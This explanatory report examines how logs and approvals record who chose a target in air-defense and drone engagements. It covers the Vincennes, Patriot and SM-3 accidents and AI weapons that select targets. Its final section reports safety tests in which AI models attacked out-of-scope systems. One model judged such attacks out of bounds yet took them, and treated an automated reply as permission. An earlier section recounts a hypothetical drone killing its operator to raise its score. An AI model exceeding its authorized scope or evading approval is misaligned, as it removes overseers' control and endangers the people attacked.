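A designer can also make the approval valid for only one object, usually with a digital signature. The operator has a private key, a secret number stored on a card or similar device. The device combines the key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that message. The check fails if even one character of the message changes.

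The message would contain the target's identity and track number, its position $x_0$ and velocity $v_0$ at time $t_0$, the interceptor, and a time at which the approval expires. Before firing, the launcher would check the signature and then check that the object it is about to attack is still the one in the message. Because the missile has moved since then, the launcher has to compare the target's current position with the place where the approved object ought to be:

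$$\lVert x(t) - (x_0 + v_0\,(t - t_0)) \rVert \le d$$

Here $x(t)$ is the target's current position, the expression in parentheses is where a missile on a straight course would be now, and $d$ is the largest gap the designer allows. If the gap is larger than $d$, or the identity has changed, the approval lapses and the launcher waits for a new one. A reassignment to a missile 20 kilometers away would fail immediately. An approval that a timer filled in would also fail, because nobody would have signed it.

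The track swap is much harder to catch. Suppose A turns sideways at 10 g, or about 98 meters per second squared. In four seconds it moves ½ × 98 × 4², or 784 meters, away from the predicted line. With $d$ set at 500 meters, the launcher would cancel the approval of A although nothing had gone wrong. With $d$ at 1,000 meters, A could turn freely, but the launcher would also accept B if B were 800 meters from the predicted point. The check is weakest when missiles are close together, which is mainly when tracking software confuses them. The launcher could instead follow A through each update from the tracking software, but then it would repeat that software's mistake.

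A signature also proves only that someone or something used the key. The console might display A while it sends the card a message about B, and the operator would sign for B in good faith. If he left an unlocked card in the reader, the assignment program could sign its own assignments. This is the same problem as with the login, but a signature looks like much stronger evidence. A signing device with its own small screen and a button to press for each signature would reduce both risks, but it would not show that the operator read the screen or understood it.

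An operator could also sign an order in advance. If the order covered the next missile bound for the same town, an investigator could use the log to check whether it covered B. In the example it did not, because B was heading for the airfield. But the launcher can't check orders sent after launch, so an interceptor that takes new targets by radio would have to verify the signature on each new order itself. A seeker that has to pick one object out of a cluster in the last seconds has only its own sensor data and no signature to check.

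### Logs that show tampering

In an append-only log, software can add entries but cannot edit old ones. The change from A to B therefore becomes a new line, and the original designation survives. To make later editing visible as well, designers can link the entries with hashes:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, \text{record}_i)$$

$H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into a string of 256 bits. In practice, nobody can find two inputs that give the same output. $\text{record}_i$ is the log's $i$-th entry, and $h_{i-1}$ is the hash stored with the previous entry.

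Suppose record 1 shows the operator designating A, record 2 shows the program switching to B, and record 3 shows the launch. An intruder who wants to blame the operator deletes record 2 and changes record 1 to "operator designates B". The stored hashes no longer match, so he has to recalculate every one from $h_1$ onward, which takes a fraction of a second if he controls the whole log. The chain is therefore useful only if someone else holds a copy of a recent hash, such as a headquarters that receives one every few seconds. Without that copy, he could also delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that passes every check. Jamming or battle damage could stop the hashes from reaching headquarters, and any entries written in the gap would have no outside protection.

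A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, true or false. It would not help with a track number that had moved, a program using the operator's login, or a timer that wrote "approved", because in each case the misleading line was there from the start. Nor would it correct a summary kept outside the log. It could even hurt the operator, because a board of inquiry that learns the log is intact may give more weight to the line "operator designated B" and less to his denial, although the hash chain shows only that nobody altered the line afterwards.

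### Recordings from outside the system

To find a track swap, investigators need data that did not pass through the software that made the mistake. A second radar could supply it, as could a recorder that stores raw measurements before the tracking software processes them. Investigators can then run a different tracking program over the measurements. They have a large advantage over the live system because they know what happened after the missiles crossed. One flew on toward the town, and the other flew toward the airfield until the interceptor hit it. Investigators can trace both paths backward to the crossing and work out which missile was which. If the missiles stayed close together for most of the flight, investigators may still be unable to tell them apart.

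The recorders' clocks have to agree. If a missile is traveling at 2 kilometers per second, a 0.15-second difference between clocks shifts its recorded position by 300 meters. If missile B were following missile A at that distance, the error would place one where the other had been.

Radar data can show which missile the interceptor hit, but not who sent it there. Showing that requires a recording of the operator's screen and controls, which would show whether the display listed A or B at 14:02:07 and which button he pressed. Even this recording would not show what he perceived, such as whether he noticed a warning in the corner of the display. Burger and colleagues had the same problem with their exercise data.

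### Asking the operator again

Requiring a new approval after any change improves the record and can also stop the interceptor from going to B, but each approval takes time. Suppose an operator needs four seconds to judge a proposed change and the assignment program runs every two seconds. By the time he answers, the program has run twice more and may have changed its proposal. If ten interceptors each need one change, he must make decisions continuously for 40 seconds, which is most of a one-minute flight.

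A designer also has to decide what happens when the operator doesn't answer. If the interceptor stays on A, it is easy to keep the record accurate, but in the worked example staying on A would add 1.2 to the expected loss, provided the system's table of values is right. If the interceptor goes to B by default, the arrangement is the same as the five-second veto, and the log has to record that nobody replied. An advance order can cover the case in which another interceptor has already destroyed A.

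Frequent requests could also train operators to approve by reflex. The log would then show a genuine, timely approval for the right target, even though the operator had hardly thought about the decision. The system would make fewer requests if it asked only before abandoning a live target and logged other changes without asking.

### What US rules ask for

"Traceable" is one of five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. It calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Most of this concerns a system's design. A manufacturer could document its software thoroughly and still have it record the operator's name beside every target, even those the software chose, so the principle doesn't guarantee that the log correctly shows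 who chose a target.

In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) tried to turn such principles into requirements that engineers can test. They compiled 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems, each of which a buyer could rewrite as a contract requirement. One group covers "operational audit logs", which should record inputs, actions, interactions and outcomes to support later analysis and legal accountability. A log that met this standard would have to include the switch from A to B.

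Another group of questions is meant to ensure that a human is legally accountable for the system at all times. A careless programmer could satisfy this by recording the operator's name for every engagement, regardless of what the software did. A commander may have to answer for a choice that a machine made, so the log needs one field for the accountable person and another for the person or machine that chose. Stumborg and colleagues wanted the Pentagon to treat features that enable ethical use as a mandatory performance requirement, which would at least force buyers and manufacturers to discuss such fields before delivery.

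*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a newer rule, an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. After a wrong engagement, these records could help investigators learn whether AI had written part of the assignment program, but they wouldn't show what the program did at 14:02:11.

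Guidance from the US National Archives comes closer to covering individual decisions. The Archives holds that agencies should keep their AI use and its results as records if they rely on them in making decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Airwars notes that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, has created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. Both measures would help in a case like the Chinese ship. For the strike in Iraq, though, investigators would have needed to link a particular AI output to a particular attack, which an archive of outputs allows only if someone also records which attack each output informed.

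Even a good record is useful only if someone reads it. The Decoder reports that before the strike on the school in Minab, the US military missed a note identifying the site as a school, and that it remains unclear whether anyone started an optional check of the underlying intelligence. The Intercept (2026) reports that in May 2026 the head of Central Command knew of only one active civilian casualty investigation arising from 13,629 munitions used in the US campaign in Iran. Air-defense crews may well review their own engagements more often. But if those inquiries are as rare, a false entry could remain in an intact log for years before anyone compares it with the radar data.

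## What did air-defense accidents show about people, machines and targets?

Investigators of air-defense accidents have had to work out which object the crew believed it was attacking and which object the weapon actually attacked. They could do this reasonably well after a US cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, because the ship had recorded its own data. The airliner's track number changed in the minutes before the attack, which makes this case the closest real counterpart to the invented example of track 4127.

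### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship shot the airliner down seven minutes later, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs those minutes from testimony and the ship's data tapes. Times are in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

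- 06:47: The ship's radar detects the airliner 47 miles away. Its transponder, a device that answers radio identification queries, sends a code of the kind civilian aircraft use.
- 06:50: An operator reads a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announces a possible F-14.
- 06:51: Captain Will Rogers tells his superiors that he intends to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight, and Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge him.
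- 06:52: The aircraft passes the 20-mile point without answering radio warnings. Rogers holds fire.
- 06:53: Another operator begins reporting that the aircraft is losing altitude.
- 06:54: Rogers turns the firing key. The first missile hits the airliner 8 miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet.

The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The operator had selected the airliner's symbol on his screen, but the device that reads identification codes picks up signals only from a set distance, which someone has to change by hand. He left it set to the distance of Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the device could have picked up a code from a military aircraft parked there. The operator then attributed the code he received to the airliner.

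The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the airliner accurately, but the crew had to judge what kind of aircraft it was. People made every decision leading to the launch, including the choice of target. The weapon hit the object Rogers had ordered it to hit, so this was not target re-selection.

### One airliner, two track numbers

The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was following it under the number 4131. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, the Vincennes then dropped its own number and adopted the one from the Sides. One operator told investigators that the number changed while the airliner was still more than 30 miles away.

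The investigation's executive summary omits this. According to the summary, the airliner received the number 4131 when the Vincennes detected it. The original number appears only in the minute-by-minute timeline.

Dotterway's 1992 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, gives a fuller account of what happened to the old number, based on interviews with Rogers.

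1. Aegis recognized that 4474 and 4131 were the same aircraft and switched to 4131 automatically, without alerting anyone. That left 4474 free for reuse.
2. The destroyer USS Spruance, in the Gulf of Oman, gave 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft, which was descending and speeding up.
3. The British ship HMS Manchester joined the data link and passed on the A-6's track, so 4474 reappeared in the Vincennes' system.
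4. With the airliner about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?"
5. An operator typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. The system returned the A-6's data, and Rogers heard that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

If this is right, Rogers asked about one aircraft and got a correct answer about another. Dotterway adds that Aegis also gave the airliner an internal number that stayed the same from detection to impact, but the operators couldn't see it. The people deciding whether to destroy the airliner were using a number that could be reassigned to another aircraft.

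In *The Fog of War* (2018), Cox, then the Navy's chief historian, presents the reuse of 4474 as established fact. He says the computer reassigned the number to the Navy jet, while Dotterway says the Spruance issued it, a difference that matters for assigning blame.

### How well the track-number account holds up

Part of the story is well supported. The investigation's timeline shows that at 06:52 an operator at a fire-control console called up track 4474 for five seconds. The data described an aircraft 110 miles to the southeast, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The airliner was then less than 30 miles to the north-northeast, lower and slower. The airliner's old number definitely belonged to another aircraft on the Vincennes' own system. The same console had followed the airliner as 4474 a few minutes earlier, so the operator may well have used the old number by mistake. Dotterway found no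 account from him in the published report.

Fogarty concluded that no "track crossover" had occurred on the data link. His reason was that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. This finding does not address Rogers's complaint, which was about the number 4474.

Other evidence in the US Department of Defense investigation counts against him. Track 4474 disappeared from the ship's system 40 seconds after the five-second look, so no later than about 06:53:45. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, placed the first report of falling altitude shortly after 06:53:45. Fogarty also found that the altitudes Rogers heard over the ship's internal circuit were correct until about then, which conflicts with Rogers's memory of a wrong answer at 20 miles. The idea of a diving fighter may have come from the reused number, but the reports just before the launch probably did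 not. The investigators estimated some of the times, so a gap of a few seconds is weak evidence.

Dotterway tried to settle the question with statistics. The correlation between recorded altitude and distance was a weak −0.29, but it became −0.997, almost a straight line, when she removed the reading from 110 miles. This is good evidence of a second aircraft, though the distance alone had already shown that. She also compared the tapes with 18 altitudes that crew members remembered. Most matched fairly well until about 06:52 and then diverged sharply, some by as much as 7,000 feet.

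That timing fits Rogers's account, since the A-6 appeared in the system at about the same moment. It also fits Fogarty's explanation that the crew was under stress, because they were approaching the point where they had to fire. The statistics are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Rogers had an obvious interest in moving some of the blame to the data link, although he told Dotterway that the track number was only part of the explanation. The fairest reading is that the old number came to refer to another aircraft, but nobody has shown how much this influenced Rogers's decision.

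### A climb that the crew remembered as a dive

The tapes leave much less doubt about what the airliner was doing. The crew's memories in this table come from the investigation's timeline.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude that crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 29 miles | 7,000 feet | 8,000 to 9,000 feet |
| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (one operator), 7,700 feet (another) |
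| 10 miles | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet (one operator), 7,800 feet (another) |
| 8 miles, at impact | 13,500 feet | about 7,000 feet |

The airliner climbed steadily until the missile hit it, but the ship's report that day put it at 7,800 feet and descending. Senior officials repeated much the same account in public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later contrasted Crowe's early statement that the aircraft was diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, with Fogarty's finding that it was climbing.

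The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but that was 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as the wreckage fell. Fogarty thought one supervisor had remembered the altitude correctly but attached it to the wrong moment.

Investigators had good reasons to believe the tapes over the crew. The ship's radar and the airliner's transponder measured altitude in different ways, and both showed the aircraft climbing. Witnesses aboard the Sides had also seen it climb. Agreement among these sources is much stronger evidence than a single log, however carefully stored.

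Analysts could determine from the tapes where the airliner was, what data the system held and which buttons many of the operators had pressed. They could not reconstruct what Rogers and two senior officers had done at their consoles, so the tapes don't show what the captain had looked at before he fired.

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist offered an explanation they called "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening may unconsciously reject or distort data that does not fit. The operator who reported the dive had a display that showed the altitude rising. The officer advising Rogers on air defense could have checked his own display, but told investigators he had relied on people he had worked with and trusted. Fogarty also offered a simpler possibility, that the operator had read out the shrinking distance and others had mistaken it for altitude.

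This was deference to colleagues, even though the system's data were correct. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on those data, so the case is not a simple warning against trusting computers. The displays still made checking harder, because the large screens that the senior officers watched could not show altitude. Fogarty recommended changing them and making the identification reader follow whichever track the operator had selected.

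The inquiry's senior reviewers disagreed about whether the false reports had mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a dive might have been pivotal. Crowe thought that unlikely, because an unidentified aircraft was flying toward a ship in combat and ignoring its warnings. Better tapes would not have resolved the disagreement, which was about what Rogers would have done with different information.

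An independent view of a target is of little use if the person who has it defers to the ship with the better radar. David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, saw that the aircraft was climbing and correctly judged it no threat. When he heard that Rogers intended to fire, he wondered what he had missed. He told the U.S. Naval Institute he had assumed that an Aegis cruiser must know something he didn't, and he later took some responsibility for not speaking up.

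### Patriot's two mistakes in 2003

The crew of the Vincennes mislabelled a target that the ship's system had tracked correctly, while in the 2003 invasion of Iraq the wrong label came from Patriot's software.

On the night of 22–23 March, a US Patriot battery began tracking a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Patriot classifies objects partly by how they fly, and it displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. To the Patriot crew, this meant that their own radar was under attack, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

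The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary describes how little the crew could check in that time. The battery sent an electronic identification query and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. It did not have the codes loaded for a second, simpler kind of query. Its full communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew did not have the wider air picture that other units shared. The crew fired and killed both airmen.

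The British inquiry found several contributing faults. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew's training had concentrated on recognizing threats and reacting quickly, with little on spotting false alarms. The inquiry also thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have done no harm in this case, but the crew believed a missile was about to hit them.

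On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, reports in *Army of None* (2018) that the unit had kept its launchers on standby. When the supposed missile appeared, an officer ordered them to "ready". Patriot was in its automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so it fired as soon as the launchers were available.

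If this account is accurate, the person gave an order to prepare, and that order met the system's last condition for an attack. A log could accurately show that a person changed the launchers' status a moment before they fired and still leave it unclear who chose to attack, because a reader could easily mistake the change for a decision to shoot. There is no public sign that the actual log misled anyone, and the investigation blamed the system's misidentification.

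In both shootdowns, the software created the target by misidentifying a friendly aircraft, rather than abandoning a target that a person had chosen. The crew that shot down the Tornado approved an attack on that misidentified object, so a rule tying approval to a single track would not have prevented the shootdown.

### Training crews to doubt the machine

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review of Patriot's performance. It judged the system a success against its main threat, since Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles without a clear failure. The board also named three weaknesses: unreliable electronic identification of friendly aircraft, poor sharing of the air picture between units, and largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software.

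That way of operating suited the heavy missile attacks that engineers had designed Patriot for. But in Iraq in 2003, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so friendly flights outnumbered the engaged missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

With numbers like these, even a very accurate classifier raises many false alarms. If it recognized all nine missiles and mislabelled only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms, and almost a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. The error rate is invented, and many of the flights never came near a Patriot battery, but the example shows why a crew judging a warning needs to know how common friendly aircraft are as well as how accurate the system is.

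The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early development, spent years studying what that would take. The Army asked him to examine the shootdowns, and he counted eleven engagements by US Patriot units in the war, two of them (18 percent) against friendly aircraft.

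Hawley traced the problem to two decisions made long before the war. Designers had automated Patriot's control functions without thinking enough about how this would affect the people supervising them. The Army had then trained crews in routine drills, as if supervising an automatic system required less skill than running it by hand. Hawley argued that it requires more, because a supervisor has to understand the tactical situation and the software's weaknesses well enough to recognize a rare wrong answer. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the warnings did little to change how crews operated it.

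In *Patriot Wars* (2017), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he concluded more broadly that a crew not trained to question an automated system leaves it fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require a person's approval. He also doubted that people can stay alert through long uneventful watches and then intervene correctly within seconds. Better training would help crews question the system, but it is much less clear that it can solve the problem of staying alert and reacting in time.

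Hawley's diagnosis is persuasive, but it explains only part of what happened. A skeptical crew in the Tornado case would still have had no transponder signal, missing codes and no view of the wider air picture, so it would have had almost nothing to check the label against. So much else went wrong in the shootdowns that they can't isolate how readily people accept a machine's answer. Experiments on automation bias can test this under controlled conditions.

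### The sailor who marked the target as friendly

In the third case, a person made the mistake. On 21 June 2017, the destroyer USS John Paul Jones fired an SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor for ballistic missiles, at a test target launched from Hawaii, and missed. *Defense News* reported the following month, citing an unnamed source, that a sailor in charge of the ship's data links had accidentally marked the target as friendly. The interceptor then destroyed itself in flight.

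If the report is right, the crew still intended to attack, but one person changed the target's identity in the system, and that entry overrode the crew's decision. Stopping was the sensible response, because an interceptor that kept attacking a target marked "friendly" would be far more dangerous than one that wasted a test. But an identity field that can stop an attack needs protection against accidental changes. It might have been enough for the system to ask for confirmation before changing the identity of a target already under attack.

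Investigators reportedly traced the failure to the sailor's entry within weeks. A test is about the easiest setting in which to find the cause of a failure. The investigators knew what the target was, where it came from and what everyone aboard was supposed to do, and missile ranges collect extensive data of their own. In a real attack, the crew would have faced several objects in the air without knowing in advance what they were, and the ship might have been damaged.

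The attribution also holds only if the sailor, and not a program using his login, made the entry. None of these accidents tested that possibility. They involved conventional software, not systems that learn from data, and no published inquiry found that a log had wrongly attributed a machine's choice to a person.

That limits the lesson of the Vincennes. Fogarty's team was right to believe the tapes over the crew, who insisted that the airliner had been diving, because the tapes recorded measurements that matched those from other instruments. In the invented case of missiles A and B, the operator would also contradict the ship's records, but he would be telling the truth. Investigators who had learned from 1988 only that tapes are more reliable than memories would probably not believe him.

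## Have AI systems chosen or changed targets on their own?

AI systems have chosen targets by themselves in tests and probably in combat. None has been confirmed to have abandoned a target that a person had designated. The air-defense accidents involved conventional software, so evidence about systems that learn from data has to come from newer weapons and tests of general-purpose AI models. The best-known story, about a drone that killed its operator, describes something that never happened.

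### The simulated drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The drone's task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. According to Hamilton, the drone earned points for destroying sites, and it killed the operator because he sometimes refused to approve a strike. When the trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried his orders.

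The Air Force denied the story within days. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes spokesperson Ann Stefanek as saying the department "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations". Hamilton told the Society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run it and didn't need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

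The War Zone reasonably cautioned that a headquarters press office might not know about an obscure test at one base. But Hamilton was the only source for the story, so his correction removes most of that doubt about the denial. Task & Purpose's article is still headlined *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*, although it includes both the denial and the correction.

The story isn't evidence of anything a machine has done, because there was no program and no result. It also leaves out a crucial detail. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator would refuse permission for four of them.

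- A drone that obeys him scores 60.
- If the drone may fire whenever nobody refuses, killing him first raises its score to 100.
- If the drone may fire only after somebody approves, killing him first cuts its score to zero.

Killing the operator therefore raises the drone's score only in an on-the-loop arrangement, or in a simulation that failed to enforce its own approval rule. Programs trained to maximize a score sometimes exploit gaps of this kind, so Hamilton was right that the idea is plausible. But a designer can close this gap by requiring the operator's approval before each attack, without making the drone any more obedient. The War Zone similarly asked why the designers would deduct points for attacks on friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible.

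### Weapons that choose targets as designed

Real weapons have selected their own targets, but in the three recent cases people had left that choice to the software.

| Case | What people set | What software reportedly chose | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlskoga, Sweden, January 2026 | The mission, its limits and the start | One vehicle among several objects | Press reports of a planned demonstration |
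| Near Chasiv Yar, Ukraine, about mid-2024 | An area in which to attack anything | The soldiers it attacked | One drone developer |
| Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, 6 July 2026 | A gas station | An object at the station, probably propane tanks | Ukrainian officials and drone experts |

The Swedish demonstration is the least disputed. The ALMA drone stayed connected throughout, and the standby pilot never had to step in, according to TechRadar. BAE Systems Bofors did not mention the strike in its release about the event. Onboard target selection predates modern AI. Israel's Harpy, a weapon in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch.

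*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by Scaleout, the company that supplied ALMA's AI, explains how such a drone chooses a target. It describes a winter strike demonstration at Karlskoga, but this may not be the same flight, because the paper names the aircraft as an Airolit S1 and lists missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles as targets, while ALMA reportedly struck an armored engineering vehicle.

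In Scaleout's system, a small computer on the drone searches camera images for objects it was trained to recognize and estimates where each one is. A weighted formula scores each object on factors such as its type, how often the camera has detected it and the software's confidence level. The drone pursues the object with the highest score. The software keeps updating the scores, so the drone can respond without an operator if a higher-priority target comes into view mid-mission.

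The target could change even without a new arrival. Suppose the score is an object's value multiplied by the software's confidence in identifying it. A radar vehicle worth 10, recognized with a confidence of 0.6, scores 6.0. A command vehicle worth 7, recognized with a confidence of 0.9, scores 6.3, so the drone heads for it. On the way, the drone gets a clearer view of the radar vehicle, and the confidence rises to 0.7. The radar vehicle now scores 7.0 and becomes the target, although neither vehicle has moved. These numbers are invented, but any system that ranks objects by uncertain scores can switch in this way unless its designers prevent it.

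The switch would be target re-selection if a person had designated the command vehicle. In Scaleout's account, the software also picked the first target, so the switch would not override a person's decision.

The drone could also attack the wrong vehicle after losing sight of its target. It flies to the target's last known position, searches again, and resumes the attack once it detects the target with enough confidence. Scaleout does not explain how the drone would tell the vehicle it lost from a similar one that had since parked nearby. The drone stores the type, confidence and time of each detection and sends these records to a ground station when it has a link. An investigator could use them to work out what the camera had picked up, but would also need the scores to reconstruct the choice.

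### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

The Ukrainian report is more dramatic and has much weaker support. New Scientist first made it public on 10 June 2026, two years after the test, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that he spoke to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy and said of the drones, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

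Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says Kyiv has not confirmed the test. An earlier item in the journal reports that the one-off mission killed two Russian soldiers. It adds that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, a restriction Kokhanovskyy wants to change. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need a person only for the last step. He knows the technology well but has a commercial reason to present it as proven.

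The accounts differ on how the drones lost contact. Small Wars Journal says they cut the link themselves after someone had switched on the autonomous mode. Homeland Security News Wire says they were cut off, which could also mean that the enemy jammed them. If their makers programmed them to disconnect, people decided in advance to give up any chance of stopping the attack, whereas a loss of control through jamming may have been unplanned.

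In either version, nobody had designated the soldiers who died, so the drones did not replace a target that a person had chosen. A log that read "operator ordered attack on area" would be accurate, but an investigator couldn't learn from it why the drones attacked those two men. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which would make it hard to check whether an attack was lawful.

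### The drone at the gas station

*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a report in The New York Times, describes a strike for which investigators in Zaporizhzhia had physical evidence. Russian operators had reportedly programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once it was close, software picked the exact object to hit, according to Ukrainian military officials and drone experts.

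They gave several reasons for thinking so, but these don't all support the same conclusion. The drone had no antenna, and the group of about six it flew in was radio silent, which suggests that nobody was steering it by radio. But a drone with preprogrammed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The Nvidia chip belonged to a Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer held images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course, so the camera and the computer could have been there only for navigation.

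The main evidence that software chose the object is the drone's code. Ukrainian officials said the computer was not encrypted and that they could read which kinds of objects the drone had learned to recognize and attack. This is strong evidence if they are right, but they represent one side in the war, and no outside expert has publicly confirmed their reading.

Nvidia confirmed that the Times' photographs showed a Jetson Orin, but those photographs were of two other drones from the same series of attacks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the Times article does not show the fatal drone's wreckage. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. That is a weaker claim than saying the computer proves what the fatal drone did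 in its last seconds.

The three people died when the drone hit a wall on its way to a gas station in a city and exploded. The software did not choose them as targets. Local air defense officials say Russia has been deliberately aiming these drones at civilian objects such as gas pumps while testing them. A record stating that Russian operators chose the gas station would therefore be true, and it would identify the people who made the most important decision. Blaming the AI for the deaths would draw attention away from those people.

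Ukraine's former defense minister, cited by Digital Trends, said the country had tested similar systems against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He said those tests had killed no civilians.

An older and more common arrangement comes closer to silent substitution than any of these cases. In many drones on both sides, a pilot selects a target by remote control and software guides the drone over the last stretch, often because jamming would break the link. If smoke hid the truck the pilot had picked and the software locked onto the one beside it, his log would still show the original truck, and with the video gone he might never learn of the change. None of the published accounts describes such a switch, but one would be hard to find because the explosion usually destroys the drone's computer.

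### AI models that went beyond their instructions

Unlike the drone cases, cybersecurity tests of general-purpose AI models include clear instructions about what the model may attack. The instructions list the computers that are "in scope", and a model that attacks anything else has gone beyond its orders.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that every model it had tested sometimes attempted this kind of cheating. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or expressly prohibited action to reach the task's goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), which reports a rate of 12.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

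In August, AISI disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 during another evaluation, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI attributes two of the 19 to its own model, which leaves 17 for Mythos 5. It also says the instructions identified the permitted networks and named several systems as off limits, so vague wording can't explain everything that went wrong.

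On 28 September AISI published the results of a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run in a simulated environment before the model's public release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model carried out a complete, unrequested attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. AISI ran the test with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, and the attacks touched no real systems.

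The zero is less reassuring than it looks, because AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. If there had been only 30 runs, a model with a true attack rate of 6.3 percent would have had about a 14 percent chance of making no attacks (0.937^30). The jump from 6.3 to 29.2 percent is harder to explain by chance, unless there were very few runs.

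AISI then rewrote the instructions to permit attacks only on a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still sometimes attacked simulated targets on the internet. In some runs, it identified an action as out of scope in its written reasoning but took it anyway, justifying it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The same reasoning could matter in missile defense, because the order "attack missile A" does not explicitly forbid attacking missile B.

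GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A log of such a run could accurately show a request followed by a reply, and a hurried reader could easily conclude that a person had given permission.

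### Why two tests of the same model disagree

OpenAI reached nearly the opposite conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company has an interest in saying so, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes it for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement. But OpenAI's system card, the technical document published with the model, describes those findings.

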